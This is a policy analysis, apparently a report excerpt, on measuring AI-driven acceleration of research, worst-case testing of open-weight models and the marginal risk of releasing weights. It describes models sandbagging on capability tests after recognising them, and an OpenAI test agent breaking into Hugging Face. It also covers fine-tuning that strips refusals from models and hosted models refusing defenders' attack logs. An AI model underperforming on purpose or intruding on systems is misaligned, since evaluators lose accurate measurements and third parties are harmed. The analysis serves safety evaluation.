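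But OpenAI defines High by the model's impact on its researchers, and a researcher with ten cheap copies of a mediocre agent may get as much done as one with a single good engineer. OpenAI's records of its own staff therefore seem closer to the definition than the tests in its system card. They still don't show whether a model has reached High, because OpenAI has not said how many successful tasks would equal one engineer.

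Anthropic came nearer to its threshold. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

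METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is a fair criticism of how Anthropic presented its result, because its estimate of 1.97 has an error of at least 30 percent either way and so cannot show that the true figure is below two.

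The choice of baseline adds to the uncertainty, because Anthropic's policy compares progress with the pace in 2018–2024, while METR used the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was faster in the later period, twice that pace is more than twice the policy's baseline.

METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. It reached this view in September, before finishing its longer study, based on access to the model, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of this view before METR approved it. Full automation is also a much higher threshold than a doubling of progress. METR had already criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking how much research could speed up before AI does all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes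 that the February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

### How the measurements go wrong

A test can underestimate a model if its elicitation is poor, meaning that the evaluators don't draw out the most the model can do. OpenAI's median researcher spends $2,400 a day on AI, so a test that allows a model $20 of computing per task doesn't show what the model can do for that researcher. Tests in which the model works alone also miss what it can do with a little guidance, which OpenAI's researchers often have to give on long tasks. Outsiders may also improve a model after its release, which would widen the gap between its test results and what it can do.

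Evaluators must also consider whether a model behaves differently because it thinks it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96 percent of cases in one of the institute's alignment tests, which check for misbehaviour. METR's *Notes* describe a related study in which AI investigators examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models are getting better at telling alignment tests from capability tests, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap.

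A model that recognises a capability test might underperform on purpose, for example to avoid restrictions. Its score would then look the same as that of a model that can't do the task. Recognising the test doesn't by itself lower the score, and may even raise it if the model puts in more effort. Evaluators can look for deliberate underperformance by training the model further on similar tasks, since a sudden jump in its score would suggest that it already had the ability. They can also compare its test results with its everyday work. A model hiding its ability would have to hold back in thousands of ordinary sessions too, in which case it would not be speeding up research very much.

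Added computing power can make AI's contribution look larger than it is. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but they also had many more chips. An earlier jump in Anthropic's scores led people to ask whether research had accelerated. Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the new model cost about five times as much to use and might be about five times as large. Gains from larger models bring future progress forward and can't continue at the same rate. METR could rule out faster growth in compute at Anthropic only because the company showed it internal data.

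Company records also lag behind the current pace of research. METR's 1.9 is an average over about a year. The average would be the same if the pace had risen evenly from its old level to 2.8 times that level by the end of the year. A model that is new this month may not have affected the record yet.

### What would support a finding of "below threshold"

Showing that a threshold has not been reached requires the whole plausible range to be below it, not only the best estimate. METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration at about twofold and would not have been surprised by threefold. That is good evidence that the company's multiplier was below five in October, weaker evidence that it was below 3.7, and no evidence that it was below two.

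A new model has no record of use inside a company, so its developer can't yet observe how much it speeds up research there. The developer could instead use METR's fixed-task method to compare it with an older model whose effect on a laboratory's progress outside evaluators have already studied. People would work on the same tasks with each model. If the new model made them no faster than the old one did, the evidence about the old model would largely apply to the new one. The trial would need a range of tasks, including some that require judgment, because one speed-optimisation exercise can't represent AI research. It would also be more relevant to proliferation if the participants came from outside the company and had roughly the chips and skills of a plausible violator.

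The share of research that AI performs would provide a rough check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this share, along with figures on the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power. A fivefold gain in output requires AI to do at least 80 percent of the work, so a company where AI does half is probably well below that gain. This assumes that the company measures the share by the human time saved rather than by lines of code or tokens, which agents produce in bulk.

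None of this is convincing if the model performed below its ability or the evaluators gave it too few resources. The evaluators would have to match the spending and tools of the company's own researchers, train the model further on the test tasks, and investigate any large difference between its test scores and its performance in daily use. Someone outside the company should also see the unredacted evidence. METR needed about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to do this at Anthropic, and the company still withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety research.

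For a much weaker model, task results alone may be enough. If it still fails at one-hour research tasks after evaluators have trained it on similar ones and given it a generous budget, it can't be doing most of a researcher's job. Evaluators need the fuller set of evidence for models near the frontier, whose task scores are too close to the maximum to rule that out.

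## Testing a model as outsiders could later modify it

An accurate measurement of what a model can do today may still be too low to base a release decision on, because people who download the weights can keep improving the model. They can undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, train it further on their own tasks, and connect it to tools that didn't exist when the developer tested it. A company that hosts its model faces the same changes, but it can retest the model every few months and withdraw it if necessary.

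The developer of an open model therefore has to estimate before release how capable others could make it. Tse and colleagues recommend judging the model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it. One such actor may be enough to spread the added capability, since it can publish its improved version for everyone else to download. Further training and new methods matter more for AI research than removing refusals, which probably matters little because developers don't train models to refuse ordinary programming and experiments.

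### What a later method could add to Llama 3 405B

Meta published Llama 3 405B in July 2024, two months before OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In early 2025, researchers published s1, a cheap way to teach a model this skill. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems with written-out reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. This training, combined with a technique that makes the model think for longer, raised its score on a difficult mathematics competition from about 27 to 57 percent. Anyone could then do much the same to Llama 3 405B. A test in July 2024 would have missed this potential because the method was not yet public.

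The computing limits in MIRI's draft treaty would not stop such improvements. The training in the experiment took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the most chips that the draft lets anyone keep undeclared. That is about 1/400 of the computation at which a developer must ask permission. Llama 3 405B has about 13 times as many parameters as the model in the experiment, so the same training would still use only about 1/30 of that threshold, although it would need more memory or a method that adjusts only some of the weights. The draft would have to rely on its ban on research to keep anyone from inventing and spreading more methods like s1's.

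The 1,000 reasoning examples came from a newer model, Google's Gemini. Developers often train on data from other models. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the American company Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training its own open model, Inkling. Normally, late improvements to an old model may not matter much, because people can usually download a newer one. For example, DeepSeek had already published a reasoning model, R1, when s1 appeared. During a halt, however, the best public model might remain the best for years. People would keep improving it, though they would have no newer models to take training data from.

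### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as an attacker could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which did not reduce its general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they taught it to make better use of a web browser and gave it specialised questions, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find. For cybersecurity, they used 264 hacking puzzles and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

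They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. That budget is large for a model of this size. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the original training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, $2 million would buy about half that time.

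Wallace and colleagues compared the modified model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High level, to help determine whether gpt-oss could reach High. They also compared it with three Chinese open models to see whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to what was already public. In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and did worse on the rest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that the modified model performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 throughout, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field.

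Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI reached this verdict and objected that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore check the scores but not whether they justify the conclusion. OpenAI also limited the review to recommendations it could carry out in 14 working days. It acted on 11 of its outside reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

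METR also pointed out that the study did not cover actors with more resources, such as a biology start-up that might retrain the model heavily and publish the result. This omission matters more for a halt than for ordinary misuse, because the most likely violators of a halt include states that can spend far more than the attacker OpenAI imagined.

### The missing test for AI research

The study left out self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's framework. Wallace and colleagues explain that gpt-oss was not close to High in this category and that a little further training was unlikely to help much. Their hacking results support this. The model mostly failed because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up too soon. AI research requires the same general skills, and training on hacking puzzles did little to improve them.

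OpenAI therefore tested only the unmodified model on AI research. The model had to fix bugs, reproduce code changes by OpenAI's own engineers, and replicate published papers. It did no better than o3 and o4-mini, although it was only two percentage points behind o4-mini on the code changes. Leaving out the worst-case version was reasonable for a model that weak, but would be hard to defend for one close to the threshold, especially after s1 showed that brief training can improve reasoning in general.

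In the best-documented worst-case test of 2026, nobody seems to have tested AI research ability either. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's tests of Inkling, a model it published in July. The company trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and checked whether they could help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. These versions gave no new uplift and performed about as well as other open models. Unlike OpenAI, the company doesn't describe training its model to be more capable in those fields, so its result is weaker evidence of what a determined expert could achieve. Outside testers also looked for scheming and sabotage. No developer appears to have published a worst-case test of AI research ability for any open model.

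Developers could run such a test with existing methods. The developer could train the model on one set of research tasks, give it the best available tools, and measure its performance on a different set. People could then work with the modified model in a timed trial like METR's. The developer should use its own unpublished training methods, as OpenAI did, because outsiders may well discover them within a year or two. Independent auditors could also run such a test if they had the weights. The UK AI Security Institute recommends this kind of full access for open-weight systems, since testing only a model's answers can't show what someone could do by modifying it.

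### Sizing the safety margin

Tests cannot include methods that nobody has invented yet, so the developer has to allow for them with a safety margin, in addition to the usual allowance for measurement error. One way to set the margin is to estimate the factor by which each kind of improvement would raise the result over a stated period, then multiply the measured result by those factors.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers get three times as much done with a new model. Over the next year, further training would raise this by a factor of 1.5, better tools by 1.3, and more computation per task by 1.2:

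3 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 7.0

Under the square-root formula, the progress multiplier rises from 1.7 to 2.6. If danger is two years of normal progress away and governments want three years of breakout time, they can allow a multiplier of at most 1.8. The model would therefore be within the limit at release but exceed it well before the year was over.

The margin only has to cover the time before the violator starts, which is roughly the time from the test until a halt begins. The breakout calculation already assumes that a violator's multiplier triples as it improves its own models, so including those gains in the margin would count them twice. The next table gives the highest progress multiplier that a model could have when the developer tests it, if governments want three years of breakout time when the halt begins. It assumes that the three improvements together keep multiplying output by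 2.3 each year.

| Time from test to halt | Later gain in output | Limit if danger is 4 years away | Limit if danger is 2 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.5 times | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 2.3 times | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 years | 5.5 times | 1.6 | No model that speeds up progress |

The bottom row may be too strict, because the gains from improving any one model probably run out. But the table also leaves out an effect that makes it too lenient. As a public model improves, a violator needs to improve it less to make it dangerous.

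Evidence on the size of these gains is limited and mixed. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the hacking ability of gpt-oss, which had already been trained extensively in reasoning and tool use. None added more than four percentage points, including having the model propose several next steps and choose the best. The model in the s1 experiment had no such training, and its mathematics score doubled. Known methods may therefore add little to a model whose developer has already used them, but a new method can add a lot at once. A margin based only on gains from known methods would have been far too small for Llama 3 405B.

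MIRI estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, which gives another rough guide. This is a threefold gain in efficiency, but part of it comes from better ways of training a model from scratch, which outsiders can't apply to finished weights. Threefold efficiency also doesn't mean threefold research output. The figure is therefore probably more useful as a high estimate than as a best guess, though the gains from a discovery on the scale of reasoning models could still exceed it.

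Extra computation may help more in AI research than in hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking puzzle to solve 75 percent of them, about 30 times the 12 attempts used for its reported score. They thought so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system, but might be feasible in a private test environment. AI research takes place in private, and a computer can often check the result, for example whether a piece of code runs faster, so a violator with enough chips could let the model keep trying. Good attempts are harder to identify on questions of judgment, such as which experiment is worth running.

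Multiplying the gains also assumes that they don't overlap. A model that has learned to check its own work may benefit less from repeated attempts, so multiplying the two gains would give too high an estimate. It is better to test training, tools and computation together where possible, and to use estimates only for what doesn't exist yet. The developer should write down the period each estimate covers and the gain it assumes, so that others can see when either turns out to be wrong.

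### Whether open models need a lower threshold

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a hosted one, because more kinds of people can use it, in more settings and without oversight. They also want developers to measure open models in the most dangerous form that modification could produce. Both precautions are sensible, but they partly address the same risk. If a developer has already trained the model to its limit and added a margin for later methods, also lowering the threshold for the same reasons would count that risk twice.

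Because publishing a model's weights is permanent, it does justify a lower limit. A host that tests its model every six months needs a margin for only six months, if it keeps the weights secure and is willing to withdraw the model. If danger is four years away, the host could accept a multiplier of 3.0. A developer that publishes the weights two years before a possible halt could accept only 1.6. Both are trying to prevent the same danger, and only the time their margins must cover differs. A host with poor security should probably use the lower figure, because a thief can modify a model as freely as someone who downloads it.

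*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights is misdirected, because fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models too. It cites an attack that worked on both the open Llama-2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. That is a good reason to test hosted models after fine-tuning as well, but a weaker argument against a separate threshold for open models, since an authority can order a company to end its fine-tuning service. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, considers fine-tuning access riskier than ordinary hosted access but less risky than releasing weights.

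*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* treats systems that can automate all human cognitive work as the main danger, and argues that weaker open models can reduce it by speeding up safety research and making society more aware of AI. If so, lowering the threshold to leave a wide margin could block models that do more good than harm. But a model that helps with safety research will usually help with other AI research too, since both involve writing code, training models and interpreting results. Anyone who counts faster safety research as a benefit of release should also count faster AI research in general as a harm.

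### What could hold back later gains

Large models need expensive hardware. Inkling has 975 billion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*), so a group with 16 H100s could run it but would have little capacity left for experiments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state's power will depend on how capable its AI is and on the number of chips available to run it. A violator's research would also depend on both. A small group would not have enough chips to make 30 times as many attempts at every task, so the developer can use a smaller margin for extra computation if it is confident that only small groups will be able to break a halt.

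Hardware is a weaker barrier to modifying the model, because one well-equipped group can do the training and publish the result. It is hardly a barrier for smaller models such as gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Lack of expertise is another barrier to most kinds of misuse, but a model that is good at AI research can explain how to fine-tune it, write the code and find the mistakes. Lack of expertise is therefore likely to be the weakest barrier for the models that a research threshold is meant to catch.

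Developers can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill. *The Open-Weight Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did little better than chance on questions about the subject but kept their general abilities, and they resisted attempts to teach them the subject with 300 million tokens of relevant text. OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It roughly halved the amount of some biology data, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and had no such reduction. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that filtering works best when it covers a whole field of science or engineering. They consider it an open question whether it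 works for dangerous skills closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computers is to defending them.

AI research looks like one of those skills. A developer could leave the entire machine learning literature out of the training data, but the model would still learn programming, statistics and mathematics. Thinking Machines suggests that filtering can work in biology because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific findings in particular documents. An AI researcher depends more on general reasoning and can look up most of the specific findings. Tse and colleagues warn that a filtered model can still use information it is given while running, and most machine learning papers are free online. Filtering might still make the model worse at judging which ideas are worth trying, but that would need to be tested experimentally.

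Tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make later harmful training fail or ruin the model, has not worked well in testing. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six such defences on four open models by continuing harmful training for longer than evaluations usually do. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The defences mostly delayed the attacker, though one kept harmfulness low on one model, and in some runs the attack also damaged the model's general ability.

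Even a defence that lasted would be difficult to apply to AI research. Its designer would have to decide which further training the model should resist, and many legitimate users want to train open-weight models on code and experiments. Blocking this would remove much of the reason for publishing the model. Tse and colleagues mention a different approach, in which developers confine selected abilities to separate parts of the model during training and leave those parts out of the release. Researchers have shown this only on a small scale, and it would work for AI research only if skill at research could be separated from ordinary programming.

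## Checking what withholding the model would delay

A model can fail every test described so far and still not be worth withholding, because the people it would help may be able to get the same help elsewhere. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds beyond that of what is already available. If two equally capable models are free to download, publishing a third adds very little risk, although publishing the first may have added a great deal.

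Someone denied access to a model might use another developer's open model, build their own, steal the weights, or train a copy on a hosted model's answers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that some actors have more of these substitutes than others. A state agency may be able to use all of them, while a small group of defenders may have none. An assessor therefore has to estimate separately how long withholding the model would delay each kind of actor.

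### How far behind the open models are

Rival open models are the easiest substitute to study, because anyone can test them. For each day in the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. Open models were four months behind on average, which is probably an underestimate. The test is lenient, since an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

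The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April, was about eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June, roughly matched a closed model from December in overall ability and one from February in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute also tested GLM-5.2's hacking skills and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. In October, Barry reported on GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest lag, putting Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind on December 3, and Amazon's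 Ergo 177 days behind.

| Source | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January–May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Digital Watch, citing CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
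| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |

The true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of eight to ten months on the private ones and four to six on the public ones. Epoch AI adds that the leading closed companies sometimes withhold their best models.

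None of these estimates measures help with AI research, and the case for a halt depends on that help. A lag of the same number of months also represents more progress when frontier models are improving faster. If the leading companies now improve their models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a six-month lag represents as much progress as a year's lag used to.

### Building, stealing and copying

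The lag of Chinese models also indicates how long a strong competitor needs to build a substitute. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that before July, American officials and AI companies were reassured by estimates of six to 12 months. But these competitors have thousands of chips and experienced staff. Most organisations that could use a published model for AI research could not build one, so withholding it might delay them by years. During a halt, inspectors would also be trying to stop anyone from building one.

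There is almost no evidence on how often AI models are stolen. Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed cases, but this proves little because a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it secret. Commey's model includes theft but doesn't estimate how often it happens. An assessor who assumes that the most capable states can steal any AI model will conclude that withholding it barely delays them. That may be true if the company has poor security, but it is also a reason to improve that security.

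Distillation, which means training a model on a hosted model's answers, clearly works to some extent, as the s1 experiment with Gemini's answers showed, but it may not transfer every skill equally well. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested in a headline that distillation might explain why one leading Chinese model was weak at hacking. One possible reason is that closed models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves few answers to train on. If so, AI research skills would not be protected in the same way, because hosted models routinely answer questions about AI research. Hosts can still look for accounts that collect answers in bulk and close them.

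### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, opened hosted access immediately and published the weights on July 27. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally did better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but worse than Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios cites a comparison by the evaluator Arena in which K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages and other front-end code.

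K3 did less well in the American government's preliminary hacking tests. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. A developer checking what K3 added would therefore have reached quite different conclusions for coding and for hacking.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone need more than twice the memory of the 16 H100s that anyone could keep undeclared under MIRI's draft treaty. Even at half a byte per parameter, they would not quite fit. A small group could run K3 slowly by keeping part of it in ordinary computer memory, but would not get much research done that way. The hardware is not a major obstacle for a state or a medium-sized company,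 since 64 H100s cost about $2 million at 2025 prices.

The protection that a model's size gives doesn't last long either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

People disagreed sharply about the release. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, conceded that K3 seemed very good. But he warned, in a post that Krywko quotes, that open weights might bring about "full AI communism" if they became the norm, which he called a dystopia. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned organisations to be careful with a model whose origins they can't fully examine. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought American companies would be wrong to give up on open weights.

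Chan also explained why Moonshot would give away its best model. Three days after the launch, demand had used up the company's computing capacity, and it stopped taking new subscriptions. Once the weights are public, other companies can serve the model from data centres they have already built. Releasing the weights makes commercial sense for a company short of chips, but it also means that a developer's own chip supply no longer limits how many people can use its model.

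In hindsight, withholding K3 would probably have held back the best public hacking ability for only a few weeks, because Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, and Barry ranks it first among open models for cybersecurity. The delay in general ability may have been longer, but probably not by much. In October, Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro online and promised to release its weights by November 4. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that the model scored 55 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, above GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. If Moonshot had withheld K3 but still published K3.1 Pro, the whole delay would have been about three months.

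### Commey's model of who has to wait

Commey's model compares release policies using these waiting times. It separates sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, from defenders, who use the AI model to protect themselves and others. If the developer withholds the AI model, each group waits for a substitute, which arrives at random at a constant average rate, λ. This rate is the sum of the rates for every route, so an adversary with a rate of 0.5 a year from rival releases and 0.45 a year from theft has a total rate of 0.95 a year. The average wait is 1/λ, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt).

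Immediate release gives everyone access from the start. What it adds for a group at time t is therefore the chance that the group would still have been waiting. The model also adds up each group's access over all future years, counting later years for less:

discounted access = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ)),

where ρ is the discount rate. The table uses the baseline rates, with ρ set at 0.35 a year.

| | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders |
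|---|---|---|
| Rate of finding a substitute, per year | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Chance of having one after a year | 61% | 50% |
| Added by immediate release, at one year | 39 percentage points | 50 percentage points |
| Discounted access if withheld | 2.09 years | 1.90 years |
| Discounted access if released | 2.86 years | 2.86 years |

Withholding the model gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. This follows because discounted access rises with λ, the rate at which a group finds substitutes. Commey calls such results elementary, but they are useful because people who argue for withholding often assume that it mainly slows down dangerous users. It can do so when adversaries find substitutes more slowly than defenders. If adversaries have a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders 1.5, release adds 3.7 times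 as much access for adversaries as for defenders after one year.

The rates aren't enough to decide whether to release a model. Commey adds a third group, opportunists, who would misuse a free model but have no means of getting a substitute, so a release gives them nearly its full capability. Commey compares four policies, accounting for misuse, defensive benefits and the impossibility of recalling the weights. With the baseline values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it 1.72 years later. Immediate release with safeguards does almost as well, hosted access does clearly worse, and release with minimal restrictions does worst.

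Commey chose these values to illustrate the model, not from measurements, and the ranking changes easily. In 2,048 combinations of inputs, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44 percent, early access for defenders in 31 percent, hosted access in 18 percent and minimal restrictions in 7 percent. Hosted access was best in 8 percent when Commey narrowed the ranges of the inputs and in 32 percent when Commey widened them. These shares are not probabilities. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities, including the waiting times for real adversaries and defenders.

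### What the model leaves out about a halt

Commey's model does not include a shutdown regime. A company that downloads the weights and uses them to build better AI does not clearly fit any of the model's groups, since it is neither attacking nor defending anyone. A halt would require governments to bind that company as well.

The waiting times also depend on AI development continuing. Adversaries find substitutes quickly in this model partly because other developers keep publishing them, which a halt is supposed to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt cuts the rate at which adversaries obtain substitutes from 0.95 to 0.1 a year, and that the remaining risk is mostly theft. The chance that they have a substitute after three years is then 26 percent instead of 94 percent, so a release just before the halt would raise their chance of access by 74 percentage points rather than 6.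 An assessor who uses today's waiting times would badly underestimate how much the release weakens a later halt, and the error grows with how effective the halt would otherwise be.

Commey's model could count this harm in the one-time penalty it applies to every open release for losses that persist because nobody can withdraw the weights. The penalty is set at 0.38 for a release with safeguards. At the baseline, raising it to about 0.73 would make hosted access as good as immediate release. The loss of a workable halt is hard to value in these units, but anyone who thinks a halt might prevent human extinction would surely put it much higher than 0.73.

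### The case for publishing

People who favour open release think that withholding models does harm that supporters of withholding rarely count, including harm to defenders against cyberattacks. In July 2026, an AI agent from OpenAI's internal tests broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Hugging Face's security team tried to use commercial hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack code. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can help stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

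Outsiders can also examine an open model much more thoroughly than a hosted one. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, writes that regulators, auditors and developers can search the weights for hidden faults or back doors before they rely on the model. They can also adapt it for a hospital or a public agency without sending private data to its maker. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. Customers of a hosted model have to trust what its maker says about privacy and accept any changes the maker makes to the model.

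Keeping the most capable models closed also concentrates power, because everyone else then depends on a few companies for a technology that may become as basic as electricity. Brooks calls this "digital feudalism". Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. Commey adds that a company selling access profits from withholding its weights whether or not this makes anyone safer. That is a good reason to be suspicious when such a company says its model is too dangerous to share.

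Brooks would therefore allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only on good evidence of a serious risk that less restrictive measures can't reduce. Brooks would also accept outside evaluation before release and a written account of the decision. The concern about power also applies to a halt. If two governments and five companies held the only models capable of research, they would be in the best position to break the halt, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

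### Replies to it

Some of these benefits don't require publication. After the Hugging Face incident, Commey suggested that companies could give vetted responders a private copy of the model to run themselves, or let them use hosted models in an emergency mode that accepts real attack code. Auditors could get full access to the weights on secure machines. These arrangements would preserve much of the benefit for large organisations, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software would probably never get access.

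Faster defence also has to be weighed against faster attack. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

Brooks's demand for evidence is reasonable for harms that a regulator can see and correct. It works less well when the possible harm is that releases make a halt impossible, because nobody would find out until governments tried to impose one. Supporters of a halt who want a model withheld should still have to name the actors it would bring within reach of the frontier and estimate how much time it would save them.

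The concern about concentrated power has no good answer. A halt is easier to enforce when few organisations can do frontier research, but people like Seger and Brooks want to avoid that concentration. Governments could reduce the conflict by guaranteeing wide hosted access on fair terms, though the hosts and their supervising authority would still have the final say. How much weight the concern deserves depends on whether someone is more afraid of dangerous AI or of the people who would control it.

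### When a rival has already released one

OpenAI uses marginal reasoning in its Preparedness Framework. The company says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that this could include releasing a model with Critical risk. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said of the new framework that "the race to the bottom is speeding up." The AI critic Gary Marcus saw the same danger in the clause about adjusting requirements.

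The clause is narrower than these reactions imply. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has released such a model, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause would therefore hardly allow OpenAI to publish its model's weights, since one downloadable model is not much better protected than another.

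But OpenAI makes these judgments itself, and it is easy to be more careful than the least careful developer. If a rival has published its weights, almost any protection on a hosted model is stronger. OpenAI could spend much less on preventing theft and still meet the condition, even though theft would also spread the model. If every company had the same clause, the one with the weakest safeguards would in effect set the standard for the others.

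This reasoning is sound for a single decision, because strict security on a model has drawbacks and does little good if an equally capable model is free to download. Repeating the decision causes problems. In the earlier example, danger is four years away, a violator works at a fifth of a leading laboratory's pace, and the best public model gives the violator a starting progress multiplier of 1.8, so the breakout time is 6.1 years. Publishing a model with a multiplier 10 percent higher would reduce the breakout time to 5.5 years. Given how uncertain these estimates are, an assessor could easily call that change negligible.

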